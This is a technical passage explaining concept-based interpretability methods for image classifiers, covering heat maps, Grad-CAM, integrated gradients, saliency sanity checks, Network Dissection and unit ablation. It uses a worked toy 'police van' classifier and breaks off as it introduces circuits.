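# Concept-based interpretability for image classifiers

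## What an image classifier computes and what it means to trace a decision to a wheel

Concept-based interpretability is a family of methods that explain a neural network's output through properties people can recognise and name, such as "wheel" or "striped". Researchers have developed these methods mainly on image classifiers, models that take an image and give a score to each label in a fixed list. A classifier may correctly give "police van" the top score for a photograph without anyone knowing whether the score depends on the wheels, the lettering along the side or the road underneath. If it depends on the road, the classifier may well fail on a van parked in a garage. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), the source of the van example, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues found that the lettering was important for this label and the asphalt was not.

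An older way to explain a single prediction is a heat map, which scores each pixel or region by its influence. Since 2017, much of the research has tried to explain predictions with concepts instead of pixels, and then to test whether those concepts are part of what the classifier computes.

### From pixels to a score

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The list doesn't label which pixels belong to a wheel. A convolutional network, long the standard design for image classifiers, processes these numbers in layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before.

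A layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter a little and repeats, until it has covered the whole image. Suppose the weights are positive on the left half of the filter and negative on the right. The sum will be large wherever a bright area meets a dark one to its right, so this filter detects a kind of vertical edge. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and the grid of activations from one filter is a channel. Since the same weights apply everywhere, identical edges at the top left and bottom right of the image produce the same value at two different places in the channel.

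A layer has many filters, so its output is a block of numbers with two dimensions for position and a third for the channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures this block as a cube. A slice at one position contains the values of every channel there, while a slice at one channel is a map of where one detector responded. The next layer's filters run over this block instead of the image and combine several channels at once, so later layers can respond to more complicated things. In GoogLeNet, the image classifier studied in that paper, early layers detect edges, and later ones detect more elaborate shapes and parts of objects.

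Real networks are large. ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) presented in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer has 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time and produce a grid of 112 by 112 positions. The grid then shrinks in stages to 7 by 7 while the number of channels grows to 2,048. Each of the 49 final positions corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the crop, but pixels from well outside the square can affect it because every filter wider than one position combines values from neighbouring positions. The weights come from training on 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. The label on a photograph of a police van names only the van, so training provides no information about which pixels belong to the wheel.

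At this point the network has 7 × 7 × 2,048 activations, about a hundred thousand, and must produce one score per label. ResNet-50 first averages each channel over the 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced this step, called global average pooling, to replace layers that had many adjustable weights and tended to overfit. Averaging removes information about position, so a strong response on the left of the grid and an equally strong one on the right give the same average.

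Each label then has its own list of weights, one per channel. Writing F₁, F₂ and so on for the channel averages, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the label's weights, the score is

S = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + b

where b is a constant called the bias. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set it to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. S is the label's logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over all labels. Many explanation methods work on the logit and not the probability, for a simple reason: the probability of "police van" can fall merely because the logit for "ambulance" went up.

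*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The model cuts an image into fixed-size patches (a 224 by 224 image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels), turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and processes the vectors as a language model processes words. Its attention layers can combine information from any patches, however far apart. An extra classification token in the sequence collects the information that the output layer uses to compute the logits.

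### Gradients, activation space and directions

Suppose raising the red value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the "police van" logit by 0.02. The logit is then changing at a rate of 2 per unit of red. The gradient of the logit is the list of these rates, one for every input number, calculated for vanishingly small changes. One can also take the gradient with respect to a layer's activations, which gives the rate at which the logit rises with each activation. In both cases the rates hold only very close to the given image, and Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) warn in *CRAFT* that they are also noisy in large vision networks.

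Activation space is a geometric way of looking at a layer, in which each image is a point and its activations are the coordinates. If the layer has three activations, the point lies in ordinary three-dimensional space. With 2,048 activations, the space can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same.

A direction in this space specifies fixed proportions in which to change the activations. With three activations, (1, 0, 0) means raising only the first, while (1, 1, 0) means raising the first two equally. A single channel is therefore one of infinitely many directions. The dot product of an image's point with a direction, scaled to length one, measures how far the point lies along that direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The dot product of the gradient with the same scaled direction is the directional derivative, the rate at which the logit rises along that direction.

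Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use this geometry to define interpretation. The network's state is in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, while people think in a space whose axes are concepts, which nobody has fully listed. An interpretation is a function from the first space to the second. Kim and colleagues do not expect this function to be perfect, since it may leave parts of the network's state unexplained and will certainly miss some human concepts.

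### Where, what and how much

Tracing a "police van" decision to a wheel requires establishing where in the image the evidence is, what it is, and how much it contributes to the score. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. A heat map for the correct label highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the stripe's colour or its shape was decisive, or how the head compares with the feathers. Achtibat and colleagues add that heat maps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species, so a reader learns very little from the location alone about why this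 bird got this label. Similarly, a bright spot over a van's wheel does not show whether roundness, black rubber or a shiny hubcap mattered, since all three are in the same place.

Knowing what evidence a classifier used can help explain its errors. Fel and colleagues give the example of a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". The heat map did not show why. Their own analysis pointed to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". The second makes sense because photographs of shovels often include people clearing snow from a driveway.

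The block of activations is divided the same way, by position and by channel. As *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out, adding up the influence at each position hides which detector was responsible, and adding it up within each channel hides where the detector responded. Keeping every activation separate preserves both but leaves tens of thousands of numbers for a single image.

How much a concept matters depends on which images are considered. Ghorbani and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern a whole class or model. Local explanations may not be enough to establish a global one. Kim and colleagues give the example of heat maps for two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one than in the other, which don't show how important ears are to the label "cat". Even when several concepts are each mildly related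 to a prediction, the one that mainly drives it may remain undiscovered, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*.

### Present, represented, used

A wheel in the photograph may not be represented in the activations. It is represented if someone who had only the activations could work out that there is a wheel. Even then, the classifier may not use that information. It does use it if changing the information would change the logit.

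The best controlled evidence comes from Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They built artificial images in which each object had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the images by just one of these properties. Then they froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier to the activations of a layer to test whether it could recover the two properties irrelevant to the task. It recovered them less accurately than it did from an untrained network, so training had partly suppressed them, but still more accurately than the one in seven expected from guessing.

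Hermann and Lampinen also used images in which small copies of one letter formed the outline of a large one. They recovered the large letter and the small letter from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet with more than 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 4.3%. A network with random weights has not learned to use anything, so being able to recover a feature from a network is weak evidence that the network uses it.

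A network can also represent a property only weakly even when that property is present in every image and predicts the label perfectly. When colour and shape both did so, colour could be recovered from the trained AlexNet's activations almost without error, but shape far less accurately. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than before training.

In the astronaut example, by contrast, if Fel and colleagues are right, the network represented ski pants and used that representation even though there were no ski pants in the picture.

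*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes information that an observer can decode from information that later computation uses. It notes that the same issue arose in neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Researchers usually test whether information is used by removing or changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. A change shows that the output depends on the part they altered, though more than one account of what that part does may fit the same result.

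### What counts as a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues describe concepts as units that people understand more easily than pixels, and concede that "a precise definition of a concept is not easy". Researchers have not agreed on one since. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, found that the most common definition is a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear" or "fluffy ear". In images these notions range from whole scenes ("sunny") through objects and their parts to materials, textures and colours. Another definition in their review also requires the feature to be important to the model's decision. This is awkward because it leaves no way to report that a wheel is present but does not matter to the decision.

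Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid the problem by formally defining a concept as a function *c* from the set of possible inputs to the range from 0 to 1. For "wheel", *c* gives 0 to an image without a wheel and 1 to an image with one, and it may give a value in between where presence is a matter of degree. This definition does not involve the network. They separately split the network at a chosen layer into a part *h* that turns the image *x* into activations and a part *g* that turns the activations into the output, so the whole model is *g*(*h*(*x*)). A concept extractor *e* maps the activations to a number from 0 to 1.

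These definitions make the earlier distinction between presence, representation and use exact. The wheel is present in image *x* to the degree *c*(*x*). The layer represents the wheel if some extractor *e* can approximate that value from the activations alone, so that *e*(*h*(*x*)) ≈ *c*(*x*) across many images. Whether the classifier uses the wheel depends on *g*, so comparing *e* with *c* cannot establish it.

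This definition is so general that almost anything qualifies as a concept. A function that returns 1 when an image has an even number of bright pixels is one, though no person would recognise it as such. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of meaning to separate evaluation. Requiring a concept to have a name also causes problems, because a name can be too broad or may not exist. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears that appear to differ in droopiness, length and surroundings, and calling them all "floppy ear" detectors loses those differences. Some familiar sights, like the column of light where the sun strikes rippling water, have no good everyday name.

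The word "concept" is also ambiguous. Yeh and colleagues loosely define a concept as a vector that represents the activations of the relevant inputs. It is clearer to use "concept" for the property of the image and "concept vector" for the direction in activation space, because whether a given vector matches its concept has to be tested.

### A toy classifier

Methods are easier to compare on a classifier small enough to work out by hand. The example here processes a single image with four regions, and its last layer has three channels, so there are twelve activations. The region names are only for the reader, since the classifier computes with numbers alone.

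| Region | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lettering | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Road | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over regions | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight for "police van" | 2 | 4 | 1 |

As in ResNet-50, the classifier averages each channel over the regions, which gives (1.5, 1, 1), and multiplies the averages by the label's weights, (2, 4, 1). The bias is zero, so the "police van" logit is 2 × 1.5 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 8.

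## Heat maps of the regions that drive a decision, 2013 to 2018

The first methods for explaining a single prediction showed only where in the image the evidence lies. Some of their scores measure how sensitive the logit is to a region, and others measure how much of the logit depends on it.

### Gradients and grey squares

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) began with a hypothetical classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. Very close to a given image, a deep network's logit behaves almost like such a sum, with the gradient supplying the weights. They therefore computed the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels, dropped the signs, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. A single backward pass through the network produces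 the whole map.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps landed on the right object by entering a 2013 contest on ImageNet, the photograph collection behind ResNet-50's 1,000 classes. Entrants had five guesses at the label and at a box around the object. The gradient method failed on 46.4% of the test images, a respectable result for a network trained on labels alone, without boxes. The winner failed on 29.9%. The maps tended to pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, so the team used colour-based segmentation to extend them over the rest.

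A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input, not how much the input's current value contributes to the output. Take the gradient of the toy classifier's "police van" logit with respect to its activations. Raising channel 1 by one unit in any region raises the channel's average by a quarter and the logit by 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. For channels 2 and 3, the logit rises by 1 and 0.25. These rates are the same in all four regions, so by this measure the empty sky is as important as the lettering. In a real network the gradient at the pixels varies from place to place, but it still measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

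In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability drop sharply and changed the top label to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car with text on it, the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer responded to the text, but the classifier was most sensitive to covering the wheel. A strong activation is therefore a poor guide to what the classifier uses.

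Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square and measures the change in the classifier's score. Because this is an intervention, it gives better evidence than a gradient, but it needs a separate run of the network for every position of the square. It also creates images unlike any in the training set. If the score falls when the square covers a van's wheel, the cause may be the missing wheel or the network's lack of training on images with grey squares.

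### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Zhou and colleagues found a map already contained in the classifier's own arithmetic. In a network with global average pooling, the last two steps, averaging and weighting, are both sums, so their order doesn't matter. One can apply the weights at each position first:

M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

where f₁(x, y) is the activation of channel 1 at position (x, y). M is the class activation map. Averaging it over all positions gives the logit (with the bias at zero), so dividing each value by the number of positions gives that position's share. For the toy classifier, with four regions, the result is:

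| Region | Weighted activations | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 |
| Lettering | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 |
| Road | 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 | 2 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 |

The shares add up to 8, the "police van" logit. The wheel and the road both score 2, but the wheel's score comes entirely from channel 1, while the road gets 1 from channel 1 and 1 from channel 3. The map has only one number per region, so it cannot show which channels contributed.

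Zhou and colleagues reached a localisation error of 37.1% in the 2014 contest, using a modified GoogLeNet and hand-tuned rules for choosing boxes. But the method only works on networks that go straight from averaging to the output. To apply it to AlexNet and VGGnet, they had to remove the final layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Grad-CAM removes that restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the label's weights with gradients, which exist for any network of this type. For each channel *k* of the last convolutional layer, they averaged the gradient of the logit S over all Z positions:

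αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y)

They then used these averages as weights and set negative totals to zero:

L(x, y) = max(0, α₁f₁(x, y) + α₂f₂(x, y) + …)

In the toy classifier, the averages are the rates worked out above, 0.5, 1 and 0.25. The wheel gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the road 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, so the map is the same as the class activation map. When more layers lie between the channels and the logit, the weights are only an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those regions probably support some other label, and they found that localisation got worse without this step.

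Grad-CAM's map is coarse: for VGG-16 it has only 14 by 14 cells, which the method stretches over the photograph. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels. Guided Backpropagation draws crisp outlines, but in a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical. Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the first label and the dog for the second. The product of the two, Guided Grad-CAM, appeared to combine crisp outlines with Grad-CAM's ability to distinguish between labels.

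### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates another weakness of gradients with a network that has one input, *x*. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give *x* no importance, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

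Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black image. One moves from the baseline *x*′ to the image *x* in a straight line, brightening every pixel in proportion, and collects the gradient along the way. The score of pixel value *i* is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

where F is the network's output and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

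The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This property concerns pixels and is unrelated to the completeness of a set of concepts. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is always the smaller one along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, gives each input half. It switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages each input's effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

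For the toy classifier, integrated gradients over the activations with a baseline of zero again gives 2, 4, 2 and 0, as does occlusion that sets a region's activations to zero. The methods agree because the logit is a weighted sum of the activations. In a deep network they can disagree, and the user then has to decide which map to trust.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Until 2018 people often judged heat maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed, as a minimal requirement, that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed.

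"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) first replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output down to the first layer, and compared the new map with the original after each stage. It also randomised one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights, and repeated the tests on small networks that classify images of digits and clothing. The second test trained new networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

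The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survived because the method multiplies by the pixel values, which puts the picture itself into the map.

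The output of Guided Backpropagation looked much like that of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues offer an explanation based on a network with one convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter positions nearby are active. The pattern of active positions stays the same across a plain surface and changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the filter has learned.

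*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) had already responded to an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), objecting that the comparison ignored signs and counted black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score exactly zero in every network, which inflates the correlation. Over the remaining pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly what one gets from multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. With the signs kept, it dropped to zero.

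Yona and Greenfeld (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021) blamed the choice of task. If a picture contains one centred object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to that object, in which case similar maps are correct. So they paired photographs, for example an espresso next to a baboon, and trained a network to label only the photograph from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for the untrained one.

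Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test, because one noise map never resembles another. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test, so any input those layers filter out stays irrelevant to the output. In their own occlusion test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

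None of these replies is an objection to the requirement itself. But failing on ordinary photographs does not prove that a method's maps are independent of the network, and passing may only mean that the maps are noisy. The checks are a useful warning against trusting a map because it looks right, but they are much less useful for ranking methods.

### Same classifier, different map

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had taken the opposite approach, making a change that should not affect a map. They trained a network on images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network that differed only in its first-layer biases, which they adjusted to compensate for the shift. Both networks give the same output for every image.

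The gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced identical maps for both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values did not, because the pixel values had changed. Integrated gradients produced matching maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value, but not when it was zero, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. The checkerboard appeared in the maps with either baseline, although it had no effect on any prediction.

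Guided Backpropagation passes this test and fails the one by Adebayo and colleagues, so neither test can certify a method alone.

### Evaluations since 2025

Researchers now usually test heat maps by deletion, removing regions in order of their scores and measuring how fast the classifier's confidence falls. The result depends heavily on what replaces the removed regions. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, and their ranking changed depending on whether the replacement was noise, a single colour or shuffled pixels.

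Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the size of this effect on a vision transformer that classifies breast scans. When they painted the removed patches black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355 (lower is better). When they instead blocked the patches inside the attention layers, so that no artificial colour entered the network, Grad-CAM and one other method scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512. The heat maps did contain information, but the black-patch test barely detected it. The study covers one classifier, which was right on only 57% of its test cases.

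Grad-CAM's success there does not carry over to every task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 kinds of map on a detector of AI-generated photographs. Twelve beat a random map on locally edited photographs and eight did on fully generated ones, but no variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either. Image generation leaves traces across the whole frame, which may not suit a method built to find objects. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and a close relative scored highest on most networks when the test was a box around the object, but tests with pixel-exact outlines showed that much of this lead came from a ceiling effect.

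Grad-CAM may also separate labels less well than the cat and dog picture suggested. *CASE* (2025) measured how far the top-scoring pixels overlap between maps of different labels on the same image, and found that the maps often look alike even for unrelated labels. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still recommends such methods for debugging and a first inspection, but considers them insufficient for explaining the internal computation.

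### One photograph at a time, and no names

Even a faithful heat map is a local explanation, meaning that it covers only one image. To get a global explanation, someone would have to look through hundreds of maps and notice what the bright spots have in common. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, call this infeasible. They instead add up each map's scores inside named segments, such as the eyes in pictures of Chihuahuas, and tabulate the totals over many images. This helps, but the names come from a separate segmentation of the picture, not from the classifier.

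A heat map also doesn't identify what the classifier recognised at the bright spot, as with the woodpecker's red stripe. People readily fill in the answer themselves, but in an experiment with captioned photographs that Yeh and colleagues describe, their accuracy was little better than chance. Later methods draw a separate heat map for each concept, but they must first find the concepts inside the network. In the toy classifier, only the channels distinguish the wheel from the road.

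## Units that respond to wheels and how the network combines them, 2014 to 2020

A channel's map shows where the channel responded. If people could also establish what it responds to, they could use each channel to name a feature and locate it. Zhou, Khosla and their team, who later introduced class activation maps, argued in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) that single units do have identifiable meanings. For example, one unit in a network trained to recognise scenes responded to table lamps. Alternatively, a part such as a wheel might correspond to a pattern across many channels.

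### Clustering activations from vehicles

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, tested the alternative on cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains. They ran cropped photographs of one kind of vehicle at a time through VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and treated the activations of all channels at a single position as one vector. They scaled each vector to length one, which kept its direction and discarded its strength. They then grouped the vectors with k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. After merging similar clusters, they had 176 for cars.

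The algorithm used no part labels, but the image patches in a cluster mostly showed the same thing, such as a wheel, a window or a headlight. By the team's rough count, the patches looked alike for about 70% of clusters and only 30% of single channels. The team then used closeness to a cluster's centre to detect parts that people had marked, and scored the results by average precision, which reaches 1 when every true example ranks above every false one. For car wheels, the best cluster scored 0.92 and the best single channel 0.86. Over seven car parts, the best clusters averaged 0.45 and the best single channels 0.38. A linear classifier trained on marked parts averaged 0.58, so the activations held more information about parts than the clusters captured.

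Clusters did not match parts one to one. Many covered two to four parts that look alike, such as side and front windows, and some covered background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes. The clustering does not use label scores, so it can show that VGG-16 represents wheels, but not that it uses them to score labels.

### Network Dissection

A person still has to name the clusters. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) returned to single channels and automated the naming. They first combined several image collections into Broden, a probe dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

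The method then treats every channel as a possible detector for every concept:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the channel's mask, M.
4. Compare M with L, the pixels that people labelled with the concept.

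The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The top line counts pixels in both M and L, the bottom line counts pixels in at least one of them, and both sums run over the whole dataset. Suppose there are two small photographs of cars:

| | Labelled "wheel" | In the mask | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Photograph 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
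| Total | 20 | 12 | 8 | 24 |

The IoU for "wheel" is 8 ÷ 24, or about 0.33. If each car covers 60 pixels and the whole mask lies on the cars, the IoU for "car" is 12 ÷ 120 = 0.1, because the mask misses most of each car. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector when its IoU exceeds 0.04, and give it the highest-scoring label, here "wheel". The cut-off is lenient, since a channel can pass when only one pixel in 24 of the combined area is in both M and L.

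The high activation threshold also hides weaker responses. Channel 1 of the toy classifier has activation 4 at the wheel and 2 at the road. With a threshold of 3, its mask would cover the wheel exactly and the channel would get the label "wheel", but its response to the road also contributes 1 to the "police van" logit of 8.

Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained on Places, a large collection of scene photographs. Raters had found 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer interpretable. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of these, and a label written by a person for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), sorts the units by type. Of the 57 interpretable units in the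 first layer, 36 responded to colours and 19 to textures. In the last convolutional layer, 114 of the 194 responded to objects and 16 to parts.

The training task affected which detectors appeared. Networks trained on scenes had a larger number of distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors. A unit's label could also change during training, as when one unit matched roads before it matched cars.

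The method can only find concepts that are in Broden. Zhou, Bau and colleagues point out that it would miss a unit that responds to the corner of a room, and might give a low score to a unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools, because the nearest label is "chair". It also cannot detect a group of units that represent a concept together.

### Rotating the activations

If most directions in activation space matched some concept, labelling a single channel would reveal little about how the network organises its information. An earlier study had found no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of units.

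Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A rotation keeps all distances and angles between points but replaces each channel with a mixture of the old ones. In the toy classifier, the wheel has activations (4, 0) on the first two channels and the lettering has (0, 4). After a 45-degree rotation, one new channel is the sum of the old two divided by √2. Its activation is about 2.8 for both the wheel and the lettering, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

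The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors than the original. The rotation lost no information, because a later layer can reverse it and produce the same output. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the layers above a rotated and an unrotated version, accuracy was 51.7% and 51.9% respectively. A classifier can therefore work about as well without channels that match concepts. Something in ordinary training makes the channels match concepts better than random directions do, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are the best directions.

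### Several channels for one concept

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single channels with directions chosen for each concept. They used Broden and the same thresholding, mostly on AlexNet, but learned a weight for every channel so that the weighted sum would pick out the concept's pixels. These weights form a vector for the concept.

In the last convolutional layer, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts. For deciding only whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image, the figure was 88.1%. Most of the exceptions had few training examples or covered a tiny part of the image. Fong and Vedaldi also varied the number of channels and found that accuracy at marking pixels peaked at about 8 channels for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

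Channels often responded to several concepts, such as one that responded to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses. Fong and Vedaldi also criticised judging a channel by the images that activate it most, because those images leave out the ones the channel misses. For many pictures of dogs, even the best "dog" channel had no activation above the threshold.

Fong and Vedaldi also compared the learned vectors to see which concepts the network represents in similar ways. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For vectors trained to mark pixels, the nearest concepts to "wheel" were "bicycle" (0.86) and "motorbike" (0.66). For vectors trained to detect a concept anywhere in the image, they were "headlight" (0.66), "car" (0.53) and "road" (0.51). Images with wheels usually contain roads too, so a "wheel" vector trained only on whole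 images may partly represent the road.

### Removing units

A channel can have a high IoU with a concept, or a combination of channels can match it well, without the classifier using the concept. In a network like the toy classifier, a first step in checking whether the concept is used is to split the logit by channel instead of by region, which gives 3, 4 and 1 for "police van". Zhou, Bau and colleagues ranked labelled units by their contributions in this way to explain predictions about people's activities. One classifier mistook gardening for cutting vegetables, and a unit that responds to tables had responded to the ground.

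For units further from the output, the usual test is to set their activations to zero and run the rest of the network unchanged. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit rarely reduces overall accuracy by much, but it substantially lowers accuracy on a few classes.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied this test to a VGG-16 trained to distinguish 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. For each scene, the researchers ranked the units by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. The top four for "ski resort" had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

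They then removed units in groups and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes. Guessing would give 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units reduced accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held for other scenes. Removing each scene's own 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average.

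Removing units is an intervention, so it gives much better evidence of what the network uses than an overlap score does. It shows that the decision depends on certain units, but their names still come from the overlap test, and the unit labelled "airplane" had an IoU of only 9%. If the "snow" unit also responds to white walls, removing it also removes information about white walls.

### From windows and wheels to a car

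Removing units does not reveal how they work together. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies this by examining the weights of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. It defines a circuit as a set of units and the weights that connect them.

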